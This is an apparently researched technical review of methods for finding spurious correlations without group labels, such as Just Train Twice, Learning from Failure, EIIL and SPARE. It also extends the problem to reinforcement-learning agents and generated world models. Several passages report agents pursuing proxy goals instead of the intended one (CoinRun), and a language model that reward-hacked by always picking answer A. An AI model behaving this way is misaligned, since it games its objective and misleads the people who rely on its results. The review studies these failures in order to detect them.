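# Finding spurious correlations without group labels, in datasets and in agents' generated experience

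## Hidden correlations, groups, and agents that learn the wrong goal

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. A model that relies on one can score very well where the link holds and fail where it breaks. These links are often unintentional. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the example of MultiNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The contradictions that crowdworkers wrote often contained words like "nobody" and "never", so a model can classify many pairs correctly by detecting negation and ignoring the rest.

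There are decent remedies when someone knows about a spurious feature in advance, but finding an unknown one is harder. Researchers have tried retraining a model on its own mistakes, clustering the mistakes, and describing them in words, nearly always on fixed datasets of images or text. Agents that learn by acting have the same problem, and some may come to do much of their learning in worlds that another model generates, where no person has looked at what happened.

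### Waterbirds

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset built by Sagawa and colleagues, in which a model classifies pictures of birds as waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or landbirds. They cut the birds out of photographs and pasted each onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background is nearly as good a guide to the label as the bird is, and it fills more of the picture.

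A group is the set of examples that share both a class label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. The landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land are exceptions, examples where the correlation does not hold (papers also call them "minority" or "bias-conflicting" examples). *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the number of training images in each group. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the test accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on each group after standard training, which minimizes the average loss over all training examples.

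| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

The same model's average accuracy is 97.3%, much higher than the last two rows would suggest, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* set. Other papers commonly do the same. The exceptions make up only 5% of this weighted average, so a model that got every one of them wrong could still reach 95%. The test set itself is balanced across backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each kind of background. If every test image counts equally, the accuracies in the table average about 86%.

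Standard training has the same weakness, since what it minimizes is also an average over the training set. With $n$ training examples, $n_g$ of them in group $g$, and a mean loss of $L_g$ within that group, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;=\; \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g .$$

Waterbirds on land carry a weight of 56/4,795, a little over 1%. The training process gains almost nothing by getting them right.

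The obvious fix for a misleading average is to report the worst group separately. Liu and colleagues define worst-group error as

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \,\big|\, g\,\big].$$

The indicator is 1 when the model $f_\theta$ gives the wrong answer for input $x$ and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the error rate within group $g$, and the maximum is the highest such rate across groups. Worst-group accuracy is one minus that maximum, which gives 72.6% here.

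Computing it requires group labels, which identify each example's group. If the whole training set has these labels, they can also be used to train a model to improve on its worst group directly. Sagawa and colleagues did this with group DRO, which minimizes the largest group loss instead of the average loss. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, group DRO reaches 91.4% accuracy on the worst group.

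Group labels are expensive. For a classifier of toxic comments, someone would have to mark every comment with every demographic identity it mentions. Arguably the larger problem is that someone must first suspect that mentions of demographic identity matter. Waterbirds doesn't have this problem, because the people who made the dataset put the spurious feature in themselves.

### A coin at the end of the level

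In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. There are no class labels, but features of the environment can accompany the reward just as a background accompanies a bird.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before.

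The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting coins. But the agent had learned a proxy goal, which is a goal that leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended one in training but to different behavior in some new situations. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations.

The word "competently" in that definition separates goal misgeneralization from failures of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it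 got stuck. Getting stuck is a failure of capability, and it is usually less harmful, since an agent that does nothing scores around zero, while the one following the wrong bot scored well below zero. Shah and colleagues also distinguish both failures from specification gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the designer's reward.

Langosco and colleagues' agents already trained on 100,000 different levels by default. To test whether more variety in the coin's position would help, the researchers trained a series of agents and varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. They counted a goal failure whenever an agent missed the coin but still reached the end of a level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure rate, and larger shares reduced it further.

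That share is surprisingly small, given that standard training on Waterbirds still failed with 5% exceptions. The absolute numbers may be part of the reason, since 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000, while Waterbirds has only 240 exceptions. The 2% figure is not a general rule. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent playing a mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

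The CoinRun agent's failure didn't show which goal it had learned, because "run right" and "get to the wall" fit its behavior equally well. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, which matched "run right". But the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The same training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, one in the agent's behavior and one in its critic.

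Guessing the proxy beforehand is no easier. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger study of this kind in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, with over 100 training pipelines and 276 test environments, each containing a pair of objects. In their mazes, agents tended to favor shape over color. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object an agent would favor in about 90% of the others. A goal from a first stage of training also still influenced agents after a second stage had rewarded something else. The preferences are therefore far from random, but they depend on the details of the set-up and the agent's whole training history, which makes it hard to list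 likely proxies from first principles.

Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) has the closest language-model example to *CoinRun*. The training questions were multiple choice, and the correct option was A. The reward was right for those questions, but the model learned to pick that position.

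### Generated worlds

A few lines of code set the coin's position in CoinRun, so anyone who thought to check could have looked it up. That isn't possible in a generated world, where a learned model produces the environment instead of a programmer writing it by hand.

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents should do most of their training in world models, because trial and error with real robots or experiments is too slow and expensive. She describes a world model as three learned parts: a model of dynamics, which predicts what the agent will observe after an action; a model of reward; and a model of the distribution of tasks. In robotics, a video generator can serve as the dynamics model, showing the result of an arm movement. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, then rates the clip as a success or a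 failure. An image editor can supply new tasks by adding objects to a scene.

A current example is Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced in late October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). It simulates interactive worlds in real time, with sound and physics, and Gemini models steer it. According to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026), DeepMind pursues this research partly as a foundation for training agents, and the first Genie, in 2024, learned the rules of its environments from unlabelled video, without a game engine.

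If kettles nearly always stand next to stoves in such a model's training footage, an agent learning to fetch the kettle might train in thousands of generated kitchens where heading for the stove works just as well. Nobody would have designed this correlation or recorded it. Yang counts it as an advantage that a model learned from data could capture the "nuanced correlations of the physical world", which hand-built simulators miss, but such a model will presumably capture accidental correlations too.

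Spurious correlations can also enter through the reward if a vision-language model that relies on them does the judging. Roder and Schweighofer's results give some reason to worry about this. They gave Waterbirds to Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, and told it to ignore the background. It classified 86.5% of the images correctly overall and 70.6% in its worst group. An agent that learned from a judge with that sort of bias would strictly be a case of flawed specification, since the reward was wrong. It might still look much like an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, especially if nobody has watched the episodes (recorded runs of the agent, with its observations, actions and rewards). Training does not require anyone to watch them, and at a large enough scale nobody could watch them all.

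### Three situations a search can face

Whether a search can find a hidden feature depends on whether the training data contain exceptions and how the model has handled them. Waterbirds is a useful example because researchers have produced all three possibilities with it.

The training set may contain exceptions that the model fails on. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they stopped standard training after a single pass through the data. The model was right on only 7.1% of the worst group's training images, and on 6.7% of that group at test. Its errors help identify the exceptions, but most of them are on other images. Average training accuracy was 86.2%, which means roughly 660 errors, and the training set has only 240 exceptions. The exceptions still hold enough information to learn from, since group DRO, with group labels and equally short training, reached 86.0% on the worst group at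 test.

Exceptions may also exist but not show up as training errors, because the model has memorized them. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network for 300 passes, and it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. At test it got 60.0% of its worst group right. (The 72.6% that Liu and colleagues report is higher at least partly because they chose their training settings by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data.) The network had memorized the exceptional images but still relied on the background for new ones. Group labels do not solve this by themselves, because once the loss is close to zero on every training example, it is close to zero in every group, and group DRO has no worst group left to work on. If training stops early, the exceptions still show up as errors, and Just Train Twice uses those errors to find them.

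A dataset may also have no exceptions. *AIM* (2025) describes a version of the dataset called Waterbirds-100%, in which every bird appears on its matching background. Roder and Schweighofer trained once on the full set and once without the two exceptional groups. Without those groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% under standard training. It fell from 82.2% to 27.6% under group DRO, as one would expect when two of the method's four groups are empty. Training errors, early or late, can't separate the bird from the background in such data, because a model can classify every training example correctly using either one. Which one it uses depends on which is easier to learn. It can also use a mixture of the two, since a model that used only the background would score zero on the exceptions rather than 33.4%.

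Like Waterbirds-100%, CoinRun with the coin always at the end has no exceptions to the correlation, and there too the result was slightly better than the worst possible. The agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels creates exceptions. For an agent, an exception is a level where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior, though the literature on regret defines such "distinguishing levels" more strictly. Memorization is probably less of a concern for agents that get a new level every episode, as Brown and Young's did, than for agents that replay a fixed set.

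It is hard to know which of these situations applies to a generated world, because counting the exceptions requires knowing the feature that the search is meant to find. Generating more data doesn't guarantee that exceptions will appear, either. A video model whose training footage shows kettles only beside stoves may never put one anywhere else, however many kitchens it generates.

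## Finding exceptions from a model's mistakes and training again

Several methods first train a deliberately limited model and treat the examples it gets wrong as likely exceptions to a spurious correlation. They then train a second model with more weight on those examples. A person could also read the list of mistakes to find out what the correlation is. However, a list that works well for retraining can be little help in identifying the correlation, and the published experiments mostly measure how well retraining works.

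### Why the easy feature comes first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained a network on images of handwritten digits, 99% of which were in a color assigned to their digit. On test images where color and digit were unrelated, it recognized 50.3% of the digits, compared with 96.4% for the same network trained without the correlation. They then reversed the task, making color the right answer and the digit the spurious feature, and the network scored 99.97%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it lowered accuracy only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the intended one.

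The training loss also differed between the two cases. In the harmful case, the loss on images that fit the correlation quickly dropped to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only once the model had nearly finished learning the other images. In the harmless case, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. Early mistakes can therefore reveal a feature only if it is easier to learn than the task.

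Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, explain this mathematically for a simplified network with two layers. Each input is the sum of a core feature $v_c$ (the bird), a spurious feature $v_s$ (the background) and noise. Early in training the network behaves almost like a linear model, and after $t$ steps the two features contribute roughly

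$$\text{core: } k\,t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{spurious: } k\,t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

to its output. Here $k$ collects the constants, $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those with the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number in the other class that have it too. For waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, the core count is 1,113 and the spurious count is 1,057 − 184 = 873. The counts are so close that the strength of the features decides the matter. If the background's squared strength is more than about 1.3 times the bird's, the background contributes more from the start. (This is a rough use of the theory, since the networks people train on Waterbirds are much deeper and have already learned from other images.)

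Yang and colleagues also prove that if the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature, it can eventually determine the network's output almost alone for most examples. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, so training on them does little to make the network use the bird. If training continues, the network fits the exceptions individually.

Stopping early or strongly penalizing large weights can prevent that. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to the end with such a penalty, the standard model was right on only 35.7% of its worst group's training images, although its average training accuracy was 97.6%.

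### Just Train Twice

The simplest method built on this is Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Train a model in the standard way for $T$ passes through the data.
2. Collect every training example it misclassifies. This is the error set, $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each member of $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new model on it in the standard way.

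The second model minimizes

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. With $\lambda = 1$ this is standard training. The choice of $T$ matters because a model that trains too briefly makes all sorts of mistakes, while one that trains too long memorizes the data and leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues settled on 60 passes and $\lambda = 100$, with a strong weight penalty and a low learning rate. On the two language datasets they used 2 passes and $\lambda = 6$. They chose these settings using a validation set with group labels.

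The main comparison includes two methods from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case over a family of possible data distributions. One is group DRO, which gives a rough upper bound on the other methods' performance because it uses group labels for the whole training set. On three of the datasets, the version compared also adds a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and test. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

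CVaR (conditional value at risk) DRO needs no group labels for training. It minimizes the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest current loss. If $\alpha$ is close to the smallest group's share of the examples, this average is an upper bound on the worst group's loss.

Two of the four datasets are new here. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond. Blond hair is correlated with being a woman, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. CivilComments contains online comments, and the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic. Toxicity is correlated with mentions of certain demographic identities. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

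| Method | Group labels for training set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

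Averaged over four datasets, Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, and its average accuracy is 4.2 points below the best on each dataset. Its weakest result is on MultiNLI, where it closes slightly less than half of the gap.

CVaR DRO does much worse than Just Train Twice, even though it also puts more weight on examples with a high loss. The main difference seems to be that Just Train Twice computes its list of examples to upweight only once. CVaR DRO recomputes its list continually, so when the extra weight lowers the loss on some exceptions, they drop off the list and other examples replace them. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 19% of the fixed error set, while their share of the CVaR list varied between 1% and 10%. At times the CVaR list included as few as 20% of all waterbirds on land.

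Liu and colleagues tried updating the error set of Just Train Twice during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes, 72.1% with one every 20, 86.8% with one every 30, and 88.6% with one every 50. The early model's mistakes are useful because that model is crude, and a better model's mistakes identify the exceptions less clearly.

### What is in the error set

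The worst group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images, and the error set contains 87.5% of them, or 49. Those 49 images are 19.1% of the error set, so the set has about 257 images. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group is in the error set, which lets us roughly estimate how many of the other images come from each group.

| Group | Training images | Approximate number in error set | Share of error set |
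|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which aren't exceptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that an undertrained model gets these images wrong because waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, so it tends to answer "landbird". The set also misses about half of the exceptions (it contains roughly 118 of the 240).

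These 257 images could easily mislead someone who didn't know about the background problem. About 80% of them show water and about 72% show waterbirds, so that person would naturally guess at first that the model has trouble with waterbirds on water, which is nearly the opposite of the truth.

The reader would do better to sort the images by label and compare each class with the full training set. About 69 of the 73 landbirds in the error set are on water, compared with 5% of landbirds in training, which is easy to notice. The difference is smaller for waterbirds, with 26% on land compared with 5% in training. To find either difference, though, the reader has to think of comparing the proportions of backgrounds.

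On CelebA the proportions are worse. The error set contains 94.7% of the blond men, but they make up only 9.4% of it, and about three quarters must be blond women. On CivilComments, reading the errors would probably not work, because the error set is in effect a list of toxic comments, with hardly any sign that identities matter. Toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and this ratio ranges only from 8.48 to 8.58 across the eight identities. Worst-group accuracy still rose by about 12 points. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

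Good retraining results are thus weak evidence that a method has found the exceptions. Three further experiments on Waterbirds point the same way:

- Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, from 86.7% to 86%.
- When they removed the waterbirds on water, it fell to 80.7%. These images are false positives for a reader, but they help the second model.
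- When they used the true group labels to give extra weight to the exceptions and nothing else, it was only 75.9%. A perfect list of exceptions did worse than the messy error set.

The counts above help to explain this. With $\lambda = 100$, about 75% of the waterbirds and about 64% of the landbirds in the second training set would have water behind them, so the background would be a poor guide to the label. Waterbirds would also no longer be rare. A single weight on all the exceptions can break the link between background and label, but it can't also correct the shortage of waterbirds.

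The swap test also means that the individual images carry little information for retraining beyond which group they belong to. A reader who studied a few of them closely to find what made each one difficult could easily focus on incidental details of pose or lighting.

### Controlling what the first model relies on

Just Train Twice depends on its first model making mistakes mainly on the exceptions to the spurious correlation. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) points out that errors from a failed first stage carry over into the second, and that the first stage adds settings to tune. Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues, tries to make the first model fail on the exceptions more reliably.

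It trains two networks side by side. The biased one minimizes a generalized cross-entropy loss,

$$\frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the right answer and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.5$, an example that the network already gets right with 90% probability keeps 95% of its usual influence, while one at 1% probability keeps only 10%. The network therefore learns most from what it already finds easy, and the easy correlation becomes stronger.

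The second network trains on the same examples, weighted by

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the ordinary losses of the biased and the second network. If an example has a loss of 3 under the biased network and 1 under the second, its weight is 0.75. If the losses are 0.01 and 0.1, its weight is about 0.09. No example ever counts as simply right or wrong, and the weights keep changing during training.

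On the colored digits, this raised accuracy on images with unrelated colors from 50.3% to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues replaced the biased partner with an ordinary network, accuracy fell back to 49.9%. The deliberately biased network was close to random guessing on the exceptions, but the ordinary network had learned enough about the digits' shapes to get about half of them right, so its losses no longer separated them well from the other images.

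Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, take a different route. Their method, EIIL, starts with a trained reference model and asks how to divide the training data into two "environments" so that the model's output means something different in each. A model that relies only on the bird should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h,$$

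where $\Phi(x)$ is the model's representation of the image. In other words, among images that look the same to the model, waterbirds should be equally common in both environments. EIIL gives each training example an adjustable probability of belonging to either environment, and changes these probabilities to violate the condition as badly as possible while the model stays fixed.

If the reference model uses only the background, one of the worst splits puts every image whose background matches its label in one environment and every exception in the other. A second model can then train with group DRO, using the inferred environments in place of group labels. On Waterbirds, most of the exceptions ended up in the same environment, and worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true group labels. The search for a split worked better when the reference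 model was not fully trained.

The resulting split can be very close to an error set. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used a faster version of the search, which put the examples the reference model got right in one environment and the ones it got wrong in the other.

They also tested an assumption that all of these methods make, which is that the reference model relies on the spurious feature. They used a two-class version of the colored digits in which color agreed with the label 85% of the time in training, and varied how many labels they flipped at random. With 25% flipped, the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time, so the reference model relied on color. At test, where the link with color was reversed, standard training scored 13.8% and EIIL 68.4%. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape was the better predictor and the reference model learned it, so standard training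 did well and EIIL failed.

EIIL tries to remove whatever feature the reference model relies on, even when it is the one the model is supposed to learn. You can't tell from the training data which feature was intended. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice make the same assumption, that whatever a limited model learns first is spurious. This is reasonable for datasets that researchers built to contain an easy spurious feature, but riskier when nobody knows whether the data contains one.

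### Separating examples before counting errors

SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses the network's output, which contains more information than whether its answer was right. It clusters the training examples of each class by that output after the first pass or two through the data. It picks the number of clusters with a standard measure of how well separated they are, then trains while sampling more often from small clusters and less often from large ones.

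SPARE clusters examples within each class, so it compares waterbirds only with other waterbirds. This avoids the error set's problem of picking out waterbirds that may score low only because their class is rare. SPARE can also find an exception that the model classifies correctly, if the model's output for it is unusual for its class. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Just Train Twice and EIIL both grouped many exceptions with the ordinary examples, which is consistent with the estimate above that the Waterbirds error set misses about half of the exceptions.

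SPARE reached 91.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, against 83.1% for Just Train Twice in the same comparison. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's clusters with the upweighting from Just Train Twice, they got 86.2%. Better detection therefore explains only part of SPARE's advantage, and most of it seems to come from how SPARE samples.

The difference was larger on UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars with two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Just Train Twice reached 55.8% and SPARE reached 76.9%. Methods that put a very large weight on a small group of examples can strengthen one correlation while weakening the other, because the small group may have its own correlation.

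SPARE also has the best example of finding a correlation that nobody had deliberately added. Yang and colleagues applied it to Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known spurious feature. They inspected the clusters after 2, 4, 6 and 8 training passes, starting with those that the model most often confused with another class, and noticed that it was classifying many frogs as insects. By the eighth pass, the insect class had split into two clusters, one of them full of green leaves. A heat map of the image regions that influenced the model's answers showed that it still relied on the leaves at the end of training.

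A person had to recognize the leaves in the pictures, but didn't need group labels. Yang and colleagues then labeled the backgrounds by hand to compare methods. SPARE had found 92.8% of the exceptions, Just Train Twice 82.6% and EIIL 78.8%. Retraining with Just Train Twice raised accuracy on the frogs among the exceptions from 80.8% to 92.3%, but lowered it on the insects among them from 91.7% to 75.0%.

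### Looking for exceptions after memorization

All of these methods have to examine the model at the right point in training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) proposes a test for models that have already fit the whole training set. The idea is that such a model classifies most examples by a shared rule but has memorized the exceptions one at a time, and that memorized answers should be more fragile.

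The test runs the finished model on each training image and on a blurred copy, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. The user has to choose the strength of the blur, but not a stopping time or a threshold. Kumar used a blur width of 21 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width.

On Waterbirds the test flagged 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Still, only 169 of the 462 flagged images were exceptions, because landbirds on land are so numerous.

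Kumar then retrained the model, sampling equally from four groups made up of the flagged and unflagged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups.

This list contains more exceptions than the error set of Just Train Twice (169 instead of about 118), and it isn't dominated by waterbirds on water. About half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, against 5% in the training set, so a reader should find the background easier to spot in that class. The pattern is less clear among the flagged landbirds, because about two thirds of them are on land, as landbirds usually are.

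The result comes from one dataset and one training run, and memorization may not explain it. Blurring removes the fine detail of the bird and leaves the broad colors of the background. A model that normally uses both would have to rely on the background, so its answer would change mainly on the exceptions, whether or not it had memorized them. Kumar's preliminary finding that the test works less well earlier in training fits either explanation, because blurring can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the model already gets the exception wrong.

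The distinction matters when the spurious correlation is unknown. If the test works because blurring preserves the background, it relies on the spurious feature being coarse and might miss one made of fine detail, such as a small watermark.

### Mislabeled and hard examples

During training, the errors on a landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" look just like those on a real waterbird on land. The background doesn't match the recorded label, so an early model's prediction is counted as wrong and the loss is high. Even a small share of wrong labels can outnumber the real exceptions. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped at random, about 456 images would have a background that matches the bird but not the label, compared with 216 correctly labeled exceptions.

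*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports this experiment. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at each level of random label flips, and includes the paper's own method, END.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
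| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |

With 10% of labels flipped, Just Train Twice did worse than standard training. With 20% flipped, its *average* accuracy was 13.5%, far below random guessing, so the second model had evidently learned the flipped labels. This is to be expected when training counts about 900 wrong labels up to a hundred times each. Learning from Failure handled the noise well on this dataset but not on CelebA, where 10% noise lowered its score from 78.8% to 8.0%.

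Even with true group labels, methods that give more weight to high-loss data are vulnerable to label noise. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds when 30% of labels were flipped. They also note that the original Waterbirds already contains some mislabeled images.

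In generated worlds, the labels would often come from an automatic judge. The vision-language model that Roder and Schweighofer tested got 13.5% of Waterbirds images wrong, a higher error rate than the one that made Just Train Twice fail. The model's errors weren't random flips, so their effect on Just Train Twice could be smaller or larger.

END looks for examples the model is uncertain about instead of ones it gets wrong. A model should be confident about an ordinary landbird on land whatever its recorded label, so a wrong label gives a high loss but low uncertainty. A landbird on water gives the model conflicting evidence and should leave it unsure. Oh and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that wrong labels are more common among the examples with the highest loss than in the whole dataset, but not among the most uncertain examples. To get usable uncertainty estimates from a neural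 network, they had to keep it from memorizing labels and becoming overconfident.

This worked for retraining, but with 30% label noise, at most 30% of the examples END selected were true exceptions. The approach is also in tension with Learning from Failure, which calls for a first model that ignores the bird completely. Such a model would be confidently wrong about a landbird on water, and would also seem confidently wrong about a mislabeled landbird on land. Uncertainty can separate the two cases only if the model has learned something about birds.

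Correcting the labels first is risky for a similar reason, since an exception can resemble an error. Jo and colleagues tested a method that corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbors. It handled random label flips fairly well, but when only the two exceptional groups had flipped labels, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% with 10% of those groups' labels wrong to 7.5% with 60% wrong. Their own method held at 78.3%, but it needs labeled examples of the exceptional groups to compare with the training data, so someone must already know what the exceptions are.

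Some examples are correctly labeled and fit every correlation, but are still hard. The 136 or so waterbirds on water in the error set are probably there because their class is rare. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that models can also do worse on groups that are more complex for them, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. Such examples may be useful for retraining a model to help its worst group, but they are false alarms in a search for spurious correlations, and they can't be identified as false alarms from the loss.

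## Choosing settings when no one has labelled the groups

Just Train Twice trains both of its models without group labels. But Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples for comparing models, so the method still needs group labels for those examples.

Methods that train without group labels still commonly use them for validation. Nine of the 16 methods listed in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) do so, including Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and EIIL. The 16 include the paper's own method.

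### What the validation labels are worth

Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the settings by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under each rule.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
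| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When settings are chosen by average accuracy, all three methods have lower worst-group accuracy than standard training had in the main comparison (72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA). The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because Liu and colleagues tuned standard training for its worst group. Still, Just Train Twice's well-known 86.7% on Waterbirds depends on a validation set with group labels, and choosing settings with those labels adds more than the 14.1 points by which the method beats standard training.

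Average accuracy was typically higher with weaker weight penalties and longer training, the conditions under which a network memorizes the exceptions in its training data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data, and lower when it trained for fewer or more.

### Why average accuracy picks the biased model

A validation set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so the spurious correlation holds there too. If its groups have the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training set, a ten-point gain in accuracy on waterbirds on land raises average accuracy by 0.12 points, and a 0.16-point loss on landbirds on land cancels that gain.

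Choosing among the finished models by average accuracy would also select the one with the lowest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Standard training has an average accuracy of 97.3% on that dataset, group DRO 93.5% and Just Train Twice 93.3%. The order on CelebA is the same, with averages of 95.6%, 92.9% and 88.0%.

Some settings make Just Train Twice behave much like standard training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that if any settings let a method learn what standard training learns, a search for the highest average accuracy will tend to select them.

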